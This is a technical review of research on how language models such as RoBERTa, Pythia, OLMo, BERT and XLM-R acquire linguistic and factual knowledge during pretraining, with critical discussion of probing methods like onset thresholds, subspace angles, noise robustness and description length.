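Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, trained a two-layer LSTM language model on 227 million tokens of Wikipedia and examined it after each of 50 pretraining epochs. They also trained LSTM taggers to predict the next word's part of speech, its semantic category, or which of 100 Wikipedia articles the text came from (its topic). They took similarity between the language model's hidden states and a tagger's as evidence that the language model had learned the property the tagger predicted.

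To measure the resemblance, SVCCA first keeps the directions in each model that account for 99% of the variance in its hidden states. It then finds pairs of directions, one from each model, whose values correlate as strongly as possible across the same text. The practical maximum score is well below 1, since two language models that differed only in their initial weights scored about 0.64.

The language model's recurrent layers were most similar to the part-of-speech tagger's. Similarity to the topic tagger was lowest and took longest to stabilise, so Saphra and Lopez concluded that the model learns part of speech before topic. However, the topic tagger was a weak basis for comparison because it predicted only 36% of topics correctly.

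Ordinary probes gave nearly flat curves over the 50 epochs, and Saphra and Lopez judged them ineffective for studying learning. The curves are more likely flat because the checkpoints were too far apart. Each batch had 40 sequences of 35 tokens, so the model had received about 162,000 updates by the end of the first epoch, and any rise may have ended before the first measurement.

Chiang and colleagues pretrained ALBERT, a relative of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer. They trained linear probes on its hidden states for four tasks, and report results mainly for layer 8. Scores for part of speech and phrase type rose quickly over the first 100,000 steps and then stopped improving. Scores for semantic roles peaked at around 150,000 steps and then declined slightly. The researchers conclude that ALBERT learns syntax and semantics at the same time. However, their plot covers a million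 steps and averages neighbouring points, so a lag of a few thousand steps between the two would be hard to see.

They found a clearer order in how ALBERT learned parts of speech. When it had to reproduce its input tokens, it learned determiners and prepositions first, then verbs, adverbs, adjectives, nouns and finally proper nouns. They also tested facts, such as a person's native language, by having the model fill in a blank. Accuracy on some kinds of fact varied widely between checkpoints, and the final model was not always the most accurate. They inferred that ALBERT forgets facts it saw long ago, but did not test this by tracking when each fact appeared in the training text.

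Liu, Wang and colleagues retrained RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters, for a million steps on 205 GB of text. They saved about 62 checkpoints, one every 20,000 steps plus extra ones during the first 12,800 steps. Only the first test in the table below uses a trained probe. The others use the model's own predictions, for example by checking whether it gives a grammatical sentence a higher score than an ungrammatical one.

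| Kind of knowledge | When RoBERTa reached 97% of its best score |
|---|---|
| Linguistic, from linear probes | 20% of pretraining |
| Linguistic, from pairs of sentences | 36% of pretraining |
| Facts and commonsense | after more than half of pretraining on most tests |
| Reasoning | largely unlearned |

The linguistic curves were also more stable than the others. Chiang and colleagues had reported that factual knowledge doesn't generally improve with more pretraining. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that it does, and they attribute the difference to the questions used. Scores leveled off early on the set that Chiang and colleagues drew on but kept improving on two others.

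Their onset measure has the weakness described above. They define it as a percentage of the best score, although they once describe it as a percentage of the improvement, which is a stricter test. The untrained model scored highest on a reasoning task about whether things are always or never true, so by their definition RoBERTa had "learned" the task before pretraining began.

Voloshina, Serikov and Shavrina (2022), in *Is neural language acquisition similar to natural?*, probed checkpoints of one MultiBERT model and a small T5, an encoder-decoder transformer, on 12 tasks in morphology, syntax and discourse. Scores rose early on morphology and syntax but slowly on discourse tasks, such as judging whether a paragraph's sentences are in a coherent order. The discourse scores often stayed close to those of probes trained on shuffled labels. Voloshina and colleagues conclude that the models learn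 grammar early and don't fully learn discourse.

The morphology task of detecting whether the subject carries a person marker had one of the highest accuracies, but probes trained on shuffled labels did just as well. The high accuracy is therefore no evidence that either model learned the property.

Voloshina and colleagues report that MultiBERT and T5 both stop improving between 500,000 and 600,000 steps, and infer that acquisition doesn't generally depend on the architecture. But MultiBERT processed 256 sequences per step and T5 only 32, so at any given step MultiBERT had processed eight times as many sequences. The models were also trained on different texts, with one seed each, so the study can't isolate the effect of architecture.

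### Training longer or training on more text

Between two checkpoints, a model receives more updates and is usually also trained on new text. A single run that never repeats its text can't separate the effects of the two.

Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, varied the amount of text directly by using finished RoBERTa models pretrained on 1, 10 and 100 million and 1 billion words, with three models for each amount. They added the original RoBERTa-base, pretrained on about 30 billion words, and three untrained models. They trained probes on ten tasks, rescaled the scores so that the worst model got 0 and the best got 1, and fitted a curve against the logarithm of the number of words.

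| Ability | Text needed |
|---|---|
| Syntactic probing tasks | about 10 million words for 90% of the improvement |
| All ten probing tasks together | under 20 million words for 90% of the improvement |
| Semantic probing tasks | still improving slightly after 100 million words |
| Pronouns that need commonsense to resolve | clear improvement only between 1 and 30 billion words |
| General language-understanding benchmarks, after fine-tuning | fastest improvement after 1 billion words on most tasks |

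Description length followed a similar pattern, falling mostly before 100 million words. When the models had to choose between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, nearly all the improvement on agreement came between 1 and 10 million words. But the models needed up to 100 million words for questions and relative clauses, which often link distant words. Zhang and colleagues point out that agreement is also far more frequent in text, so distance may not be the only reason for the difference.

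Results from models pretrained on small corpora don't show that a model learns syntax within the first 10 million words of a long run. A model pretrained on a small corpus reads the same text many times and so makes many updates. Pythia reads 2.1 million tokens per step, so it gets through 10 million words in about six steps. Its probe scores only start to rise at around step 1,000, after some 2 billion tokens. The models differ in other ways too, but six updates are too few to learn much from any text. Early in a run like Pythia's, the number of updates probably limits learning more than the amount of text does.

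Liu, Wang and colleagues found something similar when they changed RoBERTa's corpus. Increasing the Wikipedia text from 4 GB to 12 GB did not substantially change the final scores, but with a 36 GB mixture of Wikipedia, news and stories, the model learned faster and reached better final scores on every kind of knowledge. They conclude that variety may matter more than quantity. When trained on 12 GB of only Wikipedia, only news or only stories, the model still learned linguistic knowledge first, but the choice of text strongly affected how well it learned facts.

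A researcher needs several runs to separate the effect of more updates from the effect of more text. Training for more epochs on the same text shows the effect of more updates, and varying the corpus size with the number of updates fixed shows the effect of more text.

### What the public checkpoint series allow

Both Chiang and colleagues and Liu, Wang and colleagues had to pretrain their own models. Public checkpoints let other researchers test results like theirs on the same models, and some series include several pretraining seeds.

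Sellam and colleagues released intermediate checkpoints for five of their 25 BERT models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs at each of the five smallest Pythia sizes, changing both the initial weights and which examples went into each batch.

| Series | Models | Saved steps | Seeds with checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | BERT-base | every 20,000 to step 200,000, then every 100,000 to 2 million | 5 |
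| GPT-2 reproductions | small and medium | about 600, up to step 400,000 | 5 per size |
| Pythia | 14 million to 12 billion parameters | 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on to 512, then every 1,000 to 143,000 | 1 |
| PolyPythias, with the original runs | 14 to 410 million parameters | same as Pythia | 10 per size |
| OLMo 2, early-training release | 1 billion parameters | every 1,000 from 0 to 36,000 | 1 |

The MultiBERTs series can't show what BERT learns before step 20,000. The main OLMo series offer larger and newer models, but their checkpoints start late. The first available checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 comes after 1 billion tokens, according to *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026). In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) found no Olmo 3 checkpoints early enough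 to show when the model begins to prefer correct word forms. Pythia is still the best choice for studying the earliest steps, while OLMo suits abilities that need a larger model. For example, *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) tracks how OLMo 2 learns to compare the areas of countries, a task its smaller versions don't learn reliably.

### The order of acquisition in Pythia and OLMo

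Van der Wal and colleagues trained linear probes on a learned mixture of layers for seven tasks, from part of speech to sentiment and topic. At all five model sizes, scores began to rise around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, and most levelled off around step 10,000, or 20 billion tokens. Scores on syntactic and semantic tasks improved over the same period, as they did in ALBERT.

The curves were also similar across seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.99 between model sizes, but they computed it over all tasks and checkpoints together, so it would be high even if the sizes agreed only on which tasks are easy. Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had spikes in training loss and unusually low final accuracy on other benchmarks, and a researcher with a single run could have picked one of those.

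Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, found a more detailed order in the 37 early checkpoints of OLMo 2:

| Probe has to distinguish | Example | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|
| moral from neutral words | "betrayed" and "greeted" | 1,000 |
| positive from negative sentiment | "excellent food" and "terrible food" | 2,000 |
| moral from immoral acts that depend on context | lying "to protect" and "to humiliate" a brother | 5,000 |
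| grammatical from ungrammatical sentences | "handed the finished report" and "handed finished the report" | 6,000 |

Here the probes detect sentiment well before syntax. They received the average of all tokens in a sentence, so the word "terrible" can reveal the sentiment, while the two versions of the syntax example contain exactly the same words. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that onset depends on how easily individual words separate the two classes. The order on these four datasets therefore can't show whether models generally learn meaning before grammar. The onset for context-dependent morality also ranged from step 4,000 to step 7,000 across four seeds, so its place before syntax is uncertain.

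Three studies that train no probes conclude that models learn form before meaning. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found that Pythia's preference for correct endings, such as "books" over "book" after "I love", starts to grow by about 100 million tokens and levels off between 1 and 10 billion. They conclude that Pythia learns meaning later because its word vectors only approach their final direction well after 1 billion tokens. This is weak evidence, since a vector can keep changing direction long after the model has learned what the word means.

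Shirin Abkenar and colleagues measure when the probabilities first change, while Yao and colleagues count correct answers on sentences with another noun before the verb. This difference may explain why Shirin Abkenar and colleagues give an early date for endings, even though Yao and colleagues' Pythia models still failed at agreement after 1 billion tokens.

The second study, *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026), gives stronger evidence. It tests the largest Pythia model on the form and meaning of the same family of constructions at 19 checkpoints, and the model learns the form first. The third study, *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), compares features inside a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model at different points in training. The features that are most important after 1 billion and 4 billion training tokens mainly detect suffixes and irregular plurals,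 while those most important after 286 billion respond more to named entities and other abstract categories.

Probe accuracy can fall during pretraining. *Model Internal Sleuthing* reports that in OLMo 2 and Pythia, a word's dictionary form is easier to predict at early checkpoints than at the end of pretraining, while accuracy on inflection stays high. Selectivity rises over the same period, which suggests that memorising words becomes harder for a probe. An onset rule records only when a property is first learned, so it would miss the decline in accuracy on dictionary forms.

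Probes for other properties keep improving for much longer. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trains probes to separate true from false statements. On the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, their error falls from 0.286 at step 10,000 to 0.151 at the end of the first pretraining stage, and to 0.105 after the second stage. By contrast, most linguistic probes on the Pythia models had stopped improving by step 10,000.

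The 2021 finding that reasoning is largely unlearned applies to RoBERTa-base, a small model of that time trained to fill in masked words, and does not establish a limit on language models in general. The 2026 study by Liu, Sun and colleagues tests left-to-right models of up to 13 billion parameters on 91 tasks, including logic and arithmetic. These models learn copying first, then simple text operations, fact extraction and coreference, followed by logic and simple world knowledge. They learn multi-step arithmetic and more complex reasoning last.

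Liu, Sun and colleagues also tested whether models learn the parts of a task before the whole, such as forming "running" from "run" before producing "RUNNING". In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task appeared no earlier than either of its parts. That count includes ties, which are likely because the checkpoints are about 20 billion tokens apart. At that spacing, the first trained checkpoint comes at about the point where Pythia's linguistic probes level off, so the study can show the order in which models learn harder skills but not basic grammatical ones.

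## Measuring change after probe accuracy has levelled off

By pretraining step 4,000, a linear probe on the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 can tell sentences with a morally loaded word ("She betrayed the woman") from neutral ones ("She greeted the woman") with 94% accuracy, averaged over the model's 16 layers. Reblitz-Richardson kept measuring to step 36,000, and the average stayed at about 95%. The model processed about 67 billion tokens in those 32,000 steps, but the accuracy curve can't show whether this training changed how the model represents these words. *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (2024) found the same pattern at 360 checkpoints of another model, where probe accuracy on five datasets, covering subjects such as truthfulness and toxicity, rose early in pretraining and then only fluctuated.

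Accuracy measures only whether hidden states fall on the correct side of the probe's boundary. It can stay flat while the two classes move further apart, or while the directions that separate them rotate and each new probe is fitted to the rotated directions. It can also stay flat because nothing is changing, so if another measure keeps changing after accuracy levels off, that measure needs checking too.

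### Why some probes level off later

An obvious remedy is to use a harder task. Reblitz-Richardson's four tasks, with 200 to 240 sentence pairs each, differ in how much single words reveal the label. The second column below measures this with a classifier given only which words a sentence contains. Onset is the first of the 37 checkpoints at which the probe's accuracy, averaged over the layers, reaches 70%.

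| Probe has to distinguish | Accuracy from words alone | Onset (step) | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| moral from neutral words | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| positive from negative sentiment | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| moral from immoral acts that depend on context | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| grammatical from ungrammatical sentences | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

Tasks with higher word-only scores have earlier onsets. On the first two tasks, the word-only classifier passes the 70% threshold, so the probe needs little more than hidden states that distinguish words. On the grammar task, the word-only classifier does only slightly better than chance.

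This is why syntax comes last here but early in other studies. Van der Wal and colleagues' syntactic tasks include part of speech, which a probe can mostly predict from the word itself. The same caution applies to agreement. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a 410-million-parameter Pythia model to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. The probe's score, corrected for memorisation, rose fastest at around step 300. But a baseline that uses only the last word before the verb gets 84.7% right, and the probe doesn't beat it until around step 1,000, so the earlier rise is weak evidence that the model had learned agreement.

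Averaging over layers also delays the measured onset of anything that only some layers represent well. For the context-dependent moral pairs, Reblitz-Richardson also trained the probe on three types of sentence and tested it on a fourth that shares almost none of their contrasting words. Accuracy on the fourth type passed 70% by step 3,000, earlier than the onset in the table, and levelled off at about 82% by step 9,000. In the final model it was 85%, compared with 60% for the word-only classifier.

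Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model derives moral value from context, but the baseline, a word-only classifier, is too weak to establish that. The classifier treats "protect" and "safe" as unrelated, but their layer 0 vectors may well be similar, so a probe on averaged layer 0 vectors would be a fairer comparison.

Harder tasks don't solve the problem of accuracy levelling off, since their curves also go flat, at 77%. The limit could lie in the model or in what a linear probe can read from averaged tokens. Reblitz-Richardson proposes repeating the experiment on larger models to find out which.

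### Angles between probes

A linear probe's weights form a matrix with one column per label, and each column is a direction in the space of hidden states. Together the columns span a subspace, which contains everything the probe reads. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, compared these subspaces between checkpoints and between tasks. For probes A and B, the calculation is

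M = Q_Aᵀ · Q_B, angleᵢ = arccos(σᵢ)

where the columns of Q_A and Q_B are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span each probe's subspace, and σᵢ is the i-th singular value of M. An angle of 0° means that the subspaces share a direction, and 90° means that the directions have nothing in common.

If each probe has a single direction, say (1, 0) and (1, 1), the angle between their subspaces is the ordinary angle between two lines, 45°. Doubling a probe's weights doesn't change the angle, and neither does replacing its directions with others that span the same subspace. The two probes don't need the same labels or sentences, so the method can compare part of speech with sentiment.

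Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used BERT models pretrained from five seeds for 2 million steps. Scores on many tasks were already close to their final values at the first public checkpoint, step 20,000, so they trained 29 earlier checkpoints per seed themselves. Across nine tasks, they trained 2,610 probes, each taking a learned mixture of layers as input.

| Task | Probe's F1 over pretraining |
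|---|---|
| Part of speech, topic | passes 90% of its final value by about step 10,000 |
| Dependency labels, coreference | levels off at about step 100,000 |
| Named entities | still rising after step 100,000 |
| Sentiment, sentence inference | early growth, then a small further rise after step 100,000 |
| Question answering | mostly near the 50% baseline |

They conclude that BERT acquires syntax rapidly, within the first 10,000 steps, or 0.5% of full training. This describes part of speech better than dependencies, which take about ten times as long to level off. Even for part of speech, reaching 90% of the final score is a lenient test, because the untrained model already had an F1 above 60%.

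The curves are steepest between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the same range van der Wal and colleagues found in Pythia. By step 10,000, these BERT models had processed about 133 million tokens, while Pythia had processed 21 billion. The models differ in many ways, but this is further evidence that the number of updates limits early learning more than the amount of text does.

Splitting the scores by label showed that some labels kept improving after the average flattened. Most parts of speech stopped improving by step 10,000, but nouns continued. Among named entities, people and organisations improved late, while times and numbers did not. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues infer that later training mainly adds knowledge about open-ended classes of words. This analysis needs no new probes, so it is a good one to try first.

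The angles kept changing too. Between neighbouring checkpoints, a task's subspace turned by about 45° during the steep phase and by 5° to 20° at the end of pretraining. The checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart in the steep phase and 100,000 apart at the end, so the late movement was at least 200 times slower per step.

Part of the remaining movement may come from the probes. Two probes trained on the same checkpoint with different seeds won't have identical weights, so the angle between them is the natural baseline for judging whether the model has changed. The learning rate also matters. In Pythia, van der Wal and colleagues found that the angles roughly follow the learning-rate schedule, peaking near step 2,000, when the warm-up ends, and falling to about 20°. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found a looser relationship in BERT. A shrinking angle may therefore reflect smaller weight updates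 more than a stable representation of the property.

The angles between models with different seeds were above 80° at every stage. Random initialisation gives each model its own arbitrary directions, and two random directions in 768 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the large angles don't mean that the models represent grammar in fundamentally different ways. Angles are more informative when compared within one training run.

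Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that the subspaces for part of speech and dependencies were similar, while the one for topic was more distinct. The subspaces for related tasks overlapped most between steps 10,000 and 100,000, then separated towards the end of pretraining. They interpret this as sharing followed by specialisation. However, the same pattern of similarities was already present at step 0, so some of it must come from the words and labels in the datasets, and the change in overlap is better evidence about learning than the overlap itself.

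### Adding noise until the probe fails

Reblitz-Richardson's alternative is to measure how much disturbance a probe tolerates:

1. Train a linear probe on one layer's hidden states as usual.
2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the test vectors.
3. Score the same probe on the noisy vectors, without retraining it.
4. Increase σ until accuracy drops below 60%.

The result is the layer's critical noise:

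σ*(ℓ) = min { σ ∈ S : Acc(probe ℓ, h(ℓ) + ε) < 0.6 }, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

The set S originally had five levels: 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10. A probe that survived all five got the value 10. The current version of the paper adds levels of 30 and 100 for its main results.

For a linear probe, the effect of the noise depends only on how far each test vector lies from the boundary. If mᵢ is that distance, negative for vectors on the wrong side, then

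expected accuracy at noise σ = average of Φ(mᵢ / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose every test vector is on the right side at a distance of 1. Accuracy then falls to 60% at σ = 3.9, but the five-level test returns 10, because the probe still passes at 3. It returns 10 for any common distance between about 0.76 and 2.5. The test can thus miss a threefold change in distance, then jump from 3 to 10 after a tiny one. The exact value takes no more work to compute, and Reblitz-Richardson did so in a later check.

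The paper describes critical noise as sensitive to both the margin between classes and the redundancy of the encoding. For a linear probe, the two are equivalent. If four perpendicular directions each separate the classes equally well, a probe that combines them has twice the margin of a probe that uses one.

### The effect of activation scale

On the moral-word task, critical noise at first seemed to reveal a great deal that accuracy missed:

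| Step | Mean accuracy | Critical noise, all layers | Early layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 94% | 18.3 | 8.6 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 95% | 18.4 | 3.0 | 44 |
| 20,000 | 95% | 10.6 | 2.6 | 22 |
| 36,000 | 95% | 4.7 | 1.4 | 10 |

Late layers appear roughly 7 to 15 times as robust as early ones, and the whole model appears to become more fragile after step 10,000. The first version of the paper, from June 2026, presented the difference between layers as a main finding.

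Most of the difference in critical noise between layers comes from the scale of the hidden states. The typical size of their values, measured as the root mean square (RMS), grows about eightfold with depth, from 0.13 in early layers to 1.0 in late ones. Noise with σ = 1 is therefore nearly eight times the size of the signal in an early layer and about equal to it in a late one. If we multiplied all of a layer's hidden states by eight, a suitably rescaled probe would make the same predictions, but its critical noise would be eight times higher.

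This growth is common in transformers because each layer adds its output to a running total. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that if L layers add independent vectors of length 1, the expected squared length of the sum is L, so its length grows roughly as √L. That would be a factor of 4 over 16 layers. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that the growth can be faster because a layer's output often points partly in the same direction as the total so far.

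To correct for scale, Reblitz-Richardson divided each layer's hidden states by their RMS, retrained the probes and repeated the test. The late-to-early ratio dropped to about 2, and at 8 of the 37 checkpoints the layers no longer ranked in order of depth. Even the remaining factor of 2 may not be real, since dividing by the RMS equalises the size of the vectors but not the shape of their distribution. Noise that is equally strong in all directions affects a layer whose variation lies mostly in a few directions differently from one whose variation is spread more evenly.

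The decline over time also disappeared after rescaling. Mean critical noise was 13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000. A later methods note, *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026), withdraws the claim of a decline. For moral words in OLMo 2, corrected critical noise is therefore about as flat as accuracy, and the accuracy plateau may reflect a real levelling off in how the model represents these words.

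The paper still recommends unscaled noise for comparisons within one layer, including comparisons between checkpoints, but its own results contradict that advice. The unscaled average, taken over the same 16 layers at every checkpoint, fell by a factor of four while the rescaled average hardly changed, so the scale of individual layers must have changed during training. Rescaling is the safer choice for both kinds of comparison.

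The best evidence that critical noise adds information beyond accuracy comes from a fine-tuning experiment. Starting from step 1,000, Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned copies of the model on fables and fairy tales, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on text by Darwin. The best layer's accuracy ended at 74% or 75% in all three. The model trained on repeated statements had the lowest critical noise, at 1.37 after rescaling, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the others. It differed from the model trained on fables and fairy tales by 0.44, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.91. The result is fragile because the interval barely excludes zero, and rescaling had already removed about two thirds of the original gap.

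Other limits apply to every version of the test:

- The datasets are small. The context-dependent moral task has 80 test sentences, so one sentence changes accuracy by 1.25 points.
- A probe that scores below 60% without noise automatically gets the minimum value, so an early rise in critical noise partly repeats the rise in accuracy.
- The average gives most weight to the highest noise levels. One layer moving from 30 to 100 raises the mean over 16 layers by 4.4, so a median or a mean of logarithms would be steadier.
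- A layer at the cap could be much more robust than its recorded value.

The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 results use only five checkpoints, the original cap and no rescaling, so their rise from 5.3 to 6.2 after step 353,000 is weak evidence. *Output Dilution* (2026) applies the five-level test to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their subnetworks. It also measures the natural scale of each component, which readers need to interpret the noise levels.

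### Compression, selectivity and loss gradients

Description length is the more established way to measure change that accuracy misses. It falls when labels become easier to learn, even if the final score stays the same. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues divided each description length by that of the untrained model. This ratio kept falling for part-of-speech labels after F1 had levelled off. It also fell for coreference and sentence inference, although their F1 gained little.

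In the Pythia runs, however, van der Wal and colleagues found that the same ratio levelled off together with F1. A flat description length is stronger evidence of a plateau than flat accuracy, because description length has no ceiling at 100%.

It can also help to report the two parts of a variational description length separately: the bits needed to encode the probe's errors and the bits needed to describe the probe. Zhang and colleagues compared models pretrained on different amounts of text and found that the errors took steadily fewer bits as the amount of text grew. The description of the probe was generally shortest for untrained models, presumably because their probes had learned little. On many tasks, it began to get shorter only once the amount of text was large, which suggests that the labels had become simpler to extract.

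Selectivity is less useful for this purpose. Wang and colleagues measured it on 12 tasks at 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. The control scores hardly changed during pretraining, so for part of speech and named entities the selectivity curve was nearly the accuracy curve shifted down, and it levelled off when accuracy did. Selectivity is more useful when memorisation changes, as with the dictionary forms in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, where it rose mainly in the middle and late layers.

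Wang and colleagues' own measure, Concept Energy, uses the gradient of the next-token loss. For a hidden state, the gradient g points in the direction in which a small change would increase the loss fastest. The calculation finds the share of the squared gradients that lies in the probe's subspace and compares it with the share expected for a random subspace:

share = Σ ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ ‖g‖²

engagement = log₂ [share / (k/d)]

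Concept Energy = engagement of the real probe − engagement of the control probe

Here U holds k perpendicular directions that span the probe's subspace, and d is the size of the hidden state. A random subspace of 15 directions out of 1,024 would account for about 1.5% of the total. If the probe's subspace accounts for 6%, its engagement is 2, and if the control probe's engagement is 1, the Concept Energy is 1.

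Concept Energy often kept changing after probe scores had stabilised, and about 45% of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak. Part of speech had a single peak in every layer. Wang and colleagues also report that the first peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in selectivity on 11 of 12 tasks in the smaller model and 9 of 12 in the larger one. This order depends on using the first peak as the marker, since the point at which half the total Concept Energy had accumulated came before the steepest rise on only 4 of 12 tasks in each model.

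These measures can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they track different things:

| Question about training after the plateau | Measure | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Which kinds of example are still improving? | Accuracy or F1 for each label | Have enough test examples per label |
| Are the labels getting easier to learn from the hidden states? | Description length | Divide by the untrained model's value |
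| Is the probe relying less on memorised words? | Selectivity | Plot the real and control scores separately |
| Are the directions the probe reads still moving? | Angle between subspaces | Measure the angle between two probes on one checkpoint, and use evenly spaced checkpoints |
| Are the classes further apart relative to the size of the vectors? | Rescaled critical noise | Compute it from the distances instead of a few noise levels |
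| Is the next-token loss sensitive to those directions? | Concept Energy | Try more than one definition of its timing |

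## How the layers change during pretraining and fine-tuning

A curve over checkpoints usually follows one layer or combines several layers into one score. Neither kind of curve can show that a property has become easier to read at layer 8 but harder to read at layer 12. To see that, a researcher needs a separate probe for every combination of layer and checkpoint.

### Building and reading a grid

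A 12-layer model with 39 checkpoints needs 13 × 39 = 507 probes per task, or 2,535 with five seeds, which is practical with linear probes. The rules for a single curve over checkpoints still apply, including the need for an untrained model at step 0. The scores below are made up.

| | Step 0 | Step 10,000 | Step 100,000 | Step 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
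| Layer 8 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Layer 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Layer 0 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Best layer | 4 | 12 | 12 | 8 |

Each row shows one layer's scores over training, and each column shows one checkpoint's scores across layers. The best score in each column keeps rising, from 0.84 to 0.87, so the property is easier to read in the finished model than at any earlier checkpoint, though at a lower layer. A researcher who probed only layer 12 would wrongly conclude that the model began to forget the property after step 100,000.

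Pretraining has changed the weights so that layer 8 now computes what used to take 12 layers, and the layers above it then make the result harder for a probe to read. Researchers often describe this as information moving down the network, although each layer still receives its input from the layer below. A falling centre of gravity isn't enough to show this change, because it also falls when probes do worse on the top layers and no better on any lower layer.

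A falling score at one layer has three main explanations, and different tests support each of them:

| Explanation | Test | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| The property is readable at another layer | Probe every layer, then all layers together | The best layer or the combined probe keeps its score |
| The property is still there, but this probe reads it poorly | Standardise the hidden states, add probe training data, or use a small network | The later checkpoint catches up with the earlier one |
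| The model has lost the property | Both of the tests above | No layer and no probe recovers the earlier score |

The larger probe has to run on both checkpoints, because it may score higher everywhere just by learning more of the task. Calling a property "lost" can only mean that none of the probes tried could recover it. Pimentel and colleagues' argument implies that a perfect probe almost always could.

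### XLM-R across 39 checkpoints

The most detailed grids for a multilingual model come from Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models*. They retrained XLM-R, a 12-layer relative of BERT, for 1.5 million steps on web text in 100 languages, ranging from 0.1 GiB for Xhosa to over 300 GiB for English. They saved a checkpoint every 5,000 steps up to step 50,000 and every 50,000 steps after that, but none of the untrained model.

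Most of the study used linear probes trained only on the final layer, with each score averaged over five runs. The probes predicted part of speech, whether a dependency links two words, the dependency's label, and whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. The study tested transfer by training a probe on one language and scoring it on another. A task counted as learned when its score reached 98% of its best value.

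| Task | Languages | Best accuracy, lowest to highest language | Learned within a language | Average step for transfer between languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency link | 44 | 88% to 97% | by step 20,000 in all languages | 115,000 |
| Part of speech | 44 | 78% to 98% | usually within one checkpoint of dependency links | 200,000 |
| Dependency label | 44 | 55% to 93% | usually after the two tasks above | 209,000 |
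| Sentence inference | 15 | 54% to 63% | after step 100,000 in most languages | 274,000 |

Within a language, most learning comes early. Of the 13 languages with data for all four tasks, 12 follow the order in the table if the first two tasks are treated as tied. As in the RoBERTa study, the threshold is a share of the best score, not of the total gain. Recalculating the onsets as a share of the gain would require an untrained checkpoint, which is not available.

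Transfer between languages appears later, and the training step at which it appears varies greatly between language pairs. Pairs with similar syntax tend to transfer sooner on the three grammatical tasks, but syntactic similarity is almost unrelated to the timing for sentence inference. The model learns to transfer the four tasks in the expected order for only about 21% of language pairs, and Blevins and colleagues conclude that the order can vary wildly. Some regularity remains, though, since a random order would match the expected one only about 4% of the time, ignoring ties.

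Transfer between languages also depends on direction. On sentence inference, probes trained on 12 of the 14 non-English languages did at least as well on English as on their own language. Swahili and Arabic were the hardest languages to transfer into.

Late in pretraining, the final layer got worse on many tasks and languages, although the model kept improving at its pretraining task in every language. The researchers suggest that the languages compete for the model's limited capacity. To check whether other layers still held the information the final layer had lost, they probed those layers for dependency labels in Czech, English, Hindi and Japanese, and for sentence inference in Bulgarian, English, Hindi and Chinese.

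The best inner layer beat the final layer by an average of 7.6 points on dependency labels and 2.9 points on sentence inference. Lower layers kept improving after the final layer had peaked. The average layer number, weighted by score, fell by 1.1 to 2.8 layers for dependency labels and by 0.4 to 2.5 for sentence inference. The paper calls this average the expected layer, although it is not an average of gains. For these languages, the falling curve mostly reflects which layer the researchers probed. A shortage of capacity is a weaker explanation because it doesn't account for the improvement in the inner layers.

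They found the same pattern without training a probe. An alignment program matched words in English sentences with words in their translations into six languages, using only the similarity of the words' hidden states. The best inner layer scored 14.2 F1 points higher than the final layer, and the centre of gravity fell by an average of 1.7 layers. The improvement didn't reach the lowest layers, which were often poor at transfer throughout pretraining.

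### Word identity and inflection in larger models

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani also built grids for OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B, probing each model's 32 layers for dictionary form and inflection. The checkpoints run from step 5,000 to step 734,000 for OLMo and from step 1 to step 111,000 for Pythia. Both series stop a little short of 80% of the full run.

They conclude that inflection stabilises early while word identity keeps changing, particularly in later layers. Accuracy alone is weak evidence about inflection. It is already high at the earliest checkpoints, but Pythia is practically untrained after one update, so the probe must be relying on information about the word that even random weights pass on. Selectivity is stronger evidence, since it rises over the first few checkpoints and then stays near its final value. For OLMo, "early" is a long period, since the model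 has seen about 20 billion tokens by step 5,000. Most of van der Wal and colleagues' linguistic probes on smaller Pythia models had levelled off by then.

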